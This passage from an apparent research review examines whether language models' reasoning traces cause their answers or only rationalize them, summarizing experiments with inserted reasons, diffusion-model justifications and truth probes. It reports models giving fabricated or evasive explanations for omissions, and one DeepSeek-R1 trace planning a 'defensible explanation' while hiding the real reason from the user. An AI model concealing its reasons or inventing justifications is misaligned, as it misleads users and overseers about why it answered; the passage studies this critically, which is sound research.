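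The drop in hedging suggests one way an invented condition could arise. A trace might contain "maybe there were two parcels" and the final answer "one parcel came on Tuesday and another on Thursday". Without the "maybe", a stated assumption becomes an invented condition. The study doesn't show whether this happens, because it compared word counts for whole texts and didn't follow individual claims from trace to answer. Its list of hedges also leaves out "if" and "depends".

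Verdicts depended less on the layout of the prompt with reasoning, as one would expect if reasoning tied them more closely to the facts of a post, but the effect was small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three prompt layouts 69.2% of the time with reasoning and 67.8% without. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the related standard model V3.

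### Changing the reasoning

A more direct test is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using three open models and 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included one particular item in each list, which was Albert Einstein for the scientists. The researchers inserted a reason to omit that item into the model's reasoning, let the model finish its answer, and then asked why the item was missing.

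Some of the added reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as the claim that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Without an added reason, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time.

| Model | Still included the item: extreme reason | Still included the item: plausible reason | Disclosed the reason: extreme | Disclosed the reason: plausible |
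|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The answers changed so often that the traces must have had some effect on them. The cause of the omission is also known in these experiments, which is rare in research on explanations. The models usually gave a different cause or none.

Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the added reason and attributed it to the model's own decision. They sorted the other replies into fabricated explanations, which gave a specific but false reason, and evasive ones, which gave no clear reason. They describe fabrication as the usual response but report a rate only for disclosure. When the added reason was extreme, an average of 92% of replies across the three models did not disclose it. That figure includes any evasive replies,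 so it is only an upper limit on the rate of fabrication.

The paper is also unclear about which answers the disclosure rates cover. According to the method description, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but according to the experiment's setup, they asked it after all 30,000 answers. If they asked it every time, DeepSeek-R1 would often have had to explain an omission that hadn't occurred. If all its disclosures came from the 56.4% of answers that did leave out the item for a plausible reason, its disclosure rate among those answers would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%.

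Some of the fabricated explanations resemble invented conditions. In one reply, the explanation was that the list focused on scientists whose main contributions fell within the 20th century. The request already included that condition, and Einstein met it, since he published his best-known work between 1905 and 1915. In other replies, the explanation was that the list aimed for a diversity of fields, which was not a criterion in the request or the added reason. In each case, something else had determined the answer, and the model then supplied a condition that made it look principled.

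Hao and colleagues say that the models conceal the real reason, and one of their case studies supports this. DeepSeek-R1's trace contained a plan to find a "rational, defensible explanation" and a statement that the user must never know the real one. However, the instructions in that case described the model's reasoning as private, which may have prompted the secrecy. In other cases, a model might fail to repeat an extreme reason because its training discourages hateful language, which would help explain why every model disclosed plausible reasons more often than extreme ones.

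The researchers also compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity during these explanations with patterns associated with traits such as dishonesty and sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. The highest correlation, 0.56, was with sycophancy. This is weak evidence that sycophancy causes models to give false reasons, because the figure is the strongest result among the 50 requests and the model rarely disclosed, which left few honest explanations for comparison.

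### When a justification overrides a verdict

If a model's verdict depends on what it has already written, a poor justification could spoil a good verdict. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, found this in a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order, using the words on both sides of each blank. It can therefore settle the verdict at the end of an answer before writing the justification in the middle.

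The model, LLaDA-8B, had to judge claims from the AVeriTeC dataset as true or false, with no option for a mixed verdict, using evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had filled in a set share of the rest of the answer. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay, 79.2% when half of the rest had to come first, and 71.9% when 90% did. While the verdict was blank, Devasier could see which word the model would have put there. That word was often right at first but changed to the wrong one as the justification grew.

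The paper's other accuracy figures imply that about 71% of the claims were false, so answering "false" every time would have scored about as well as the model did with the longest delay.

When Devasier fixed the wrong verdict in advance and let the model write the justification, 44% of the justifications contradicted that verdict and supported the right one. Another 37% contained errors of logic, 13% contained facts that weren't in the evidence, and 6% had other faults. The 13% are the clearest examples here of a model inventing support for a verdict it had already been given. In one faulty justification, the model rejected the claim that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. It gave the date as September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

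Devasier then masked words in these justifications that would reveal the verdict, such as "true" and "refuted", and gave them to the model with only the verdict left blank. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the model received justifications written by the dataset's annotators. The verdict and the justification therefore each depended on the other. A researcher who sees only a finished answer from such a model can't tell whether the verdict or the justification came first.

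Models that write left to right may not lose accuracy in the same way. They have no blank verdict to fill in early, and writing the justification first is normal for them. Delaying the verdict stopped LLaDA-8B from using the order it would otherwise have used. The justifications were also only about 48 tokens long, which leaves little room to correct a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model in the same study, did slightly better when it wrote the justification first (72.5%, against 69.7%). Devasier tested one diffusion model on one task and says the effect may not extend even to other diffusion models.

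Left-to-right models depend on what they have already written, as the altered lists show. A mistaken justification could also mislead them, but not necessarily more often than a sound justification helps them.

### Reading a verdict from internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. It therefore doesn't rely on the model's explanations. (Xu's recognition probe was different, since it asked the model a question in words.) Many probes sort statements only into true and false, so they have no category for statements the model knows nothing about.

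Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe with a third category, "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. It works in several steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity at every token of a statement, instead of only the last one.
2. Train three classifiers, which separate true statements, false statements and "neither" statements from the rest.
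3. Focus each classifier on the tokens that carry the most information and complete the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia".
4. Combine the three scores into probabilities, and use a conformal method to give a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set with several labels means that the probe is uncertain.

The researchers tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Averaged over models and subjects, the new probe scored higher than older probes designed for two categories, and it generalized better to subjects it hadn't been trained on. The older probes often confidently labelled "neither" statements true or false.

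The new probe also did better than asking the models in words, because the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often. Some overcommitment may therefore happen when a model turns its internal state into a verdict. The internal state could indicate no support either way, and the model could still answer "false".

To check whether the models use what the probe found, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed each model's internal activity along the direction the probe associated with "true". At the strongest setting, the effects on the probabilities of a statement's correct ending and a random ending differed by about 0.44 standard deviations. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which is another reason to doubt that a single scale from false to true captures what a model represents.

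The third category is narrower than its name suggests, because all the "neither" statements were about made-up things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe might learn to recognise unfamiliar names instead of a lack of knowledge, and a test on new subjects wouldn't rule this out if it also used made-up names. The researchers say that the category needs further testing on ambiguous and context-dependent facts.

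The probe has no category for statements that call for a conditional verdict, such as "Water boils at 93°C". It might label such a statement "true", "false" or "neither", or return a set containing both "true" and "false", but that set could equally mean that the probe's confidence was low.

The probe might be more useful for checking the condition on its own. If a model wrote that there was a second parcel while the probe classified "There was a second parcel" as "neither", this would suggest that the model had no internal support for the claim. But the researchers trained the probe on general facts in isolated sentences, not on claims about events described in a prompt. Even if it worked on the parcel claim, it would show only that the condition lacked support, not whether the model added it before or after settling on the verdict.

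### Which causes remain untested

The altered lists give good evidence that words in a trace can change what a left-to-right model answers. A second parcel that appeared in a trace could therefore cause the verdict "both are true". The same experiments, and the justifications for fixed verdicts in Devasier's study, show that models can also give reasons that played no part in the answer. An invented condition may therefore cause a verdict or only be offered as a reason for it, but none of these studies measured how often either happens when models compare two statements.

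Xu's experiments don't fill this gap, because neither the recognition probe nor the token probabilities captured when a model settled on its verdict. None of these studies tested the training-incentives explanation either, because none varied a model's training while keeping everything else the same.

An experimenter could test the parcel case directly by collecting traces in which a model introduces a second parcel unprompted, replacing that sentence with "there was only one parcel", and letting the model continue. They would then compare the results with traces in which they had changed an irrelevant sentence. If "both are true" usually disappeared, the second parcel was probably a cause of the verdict. If the model kept the verdict and supplied a different story, the second parcel was probably a justification for an answer the model had already reached.
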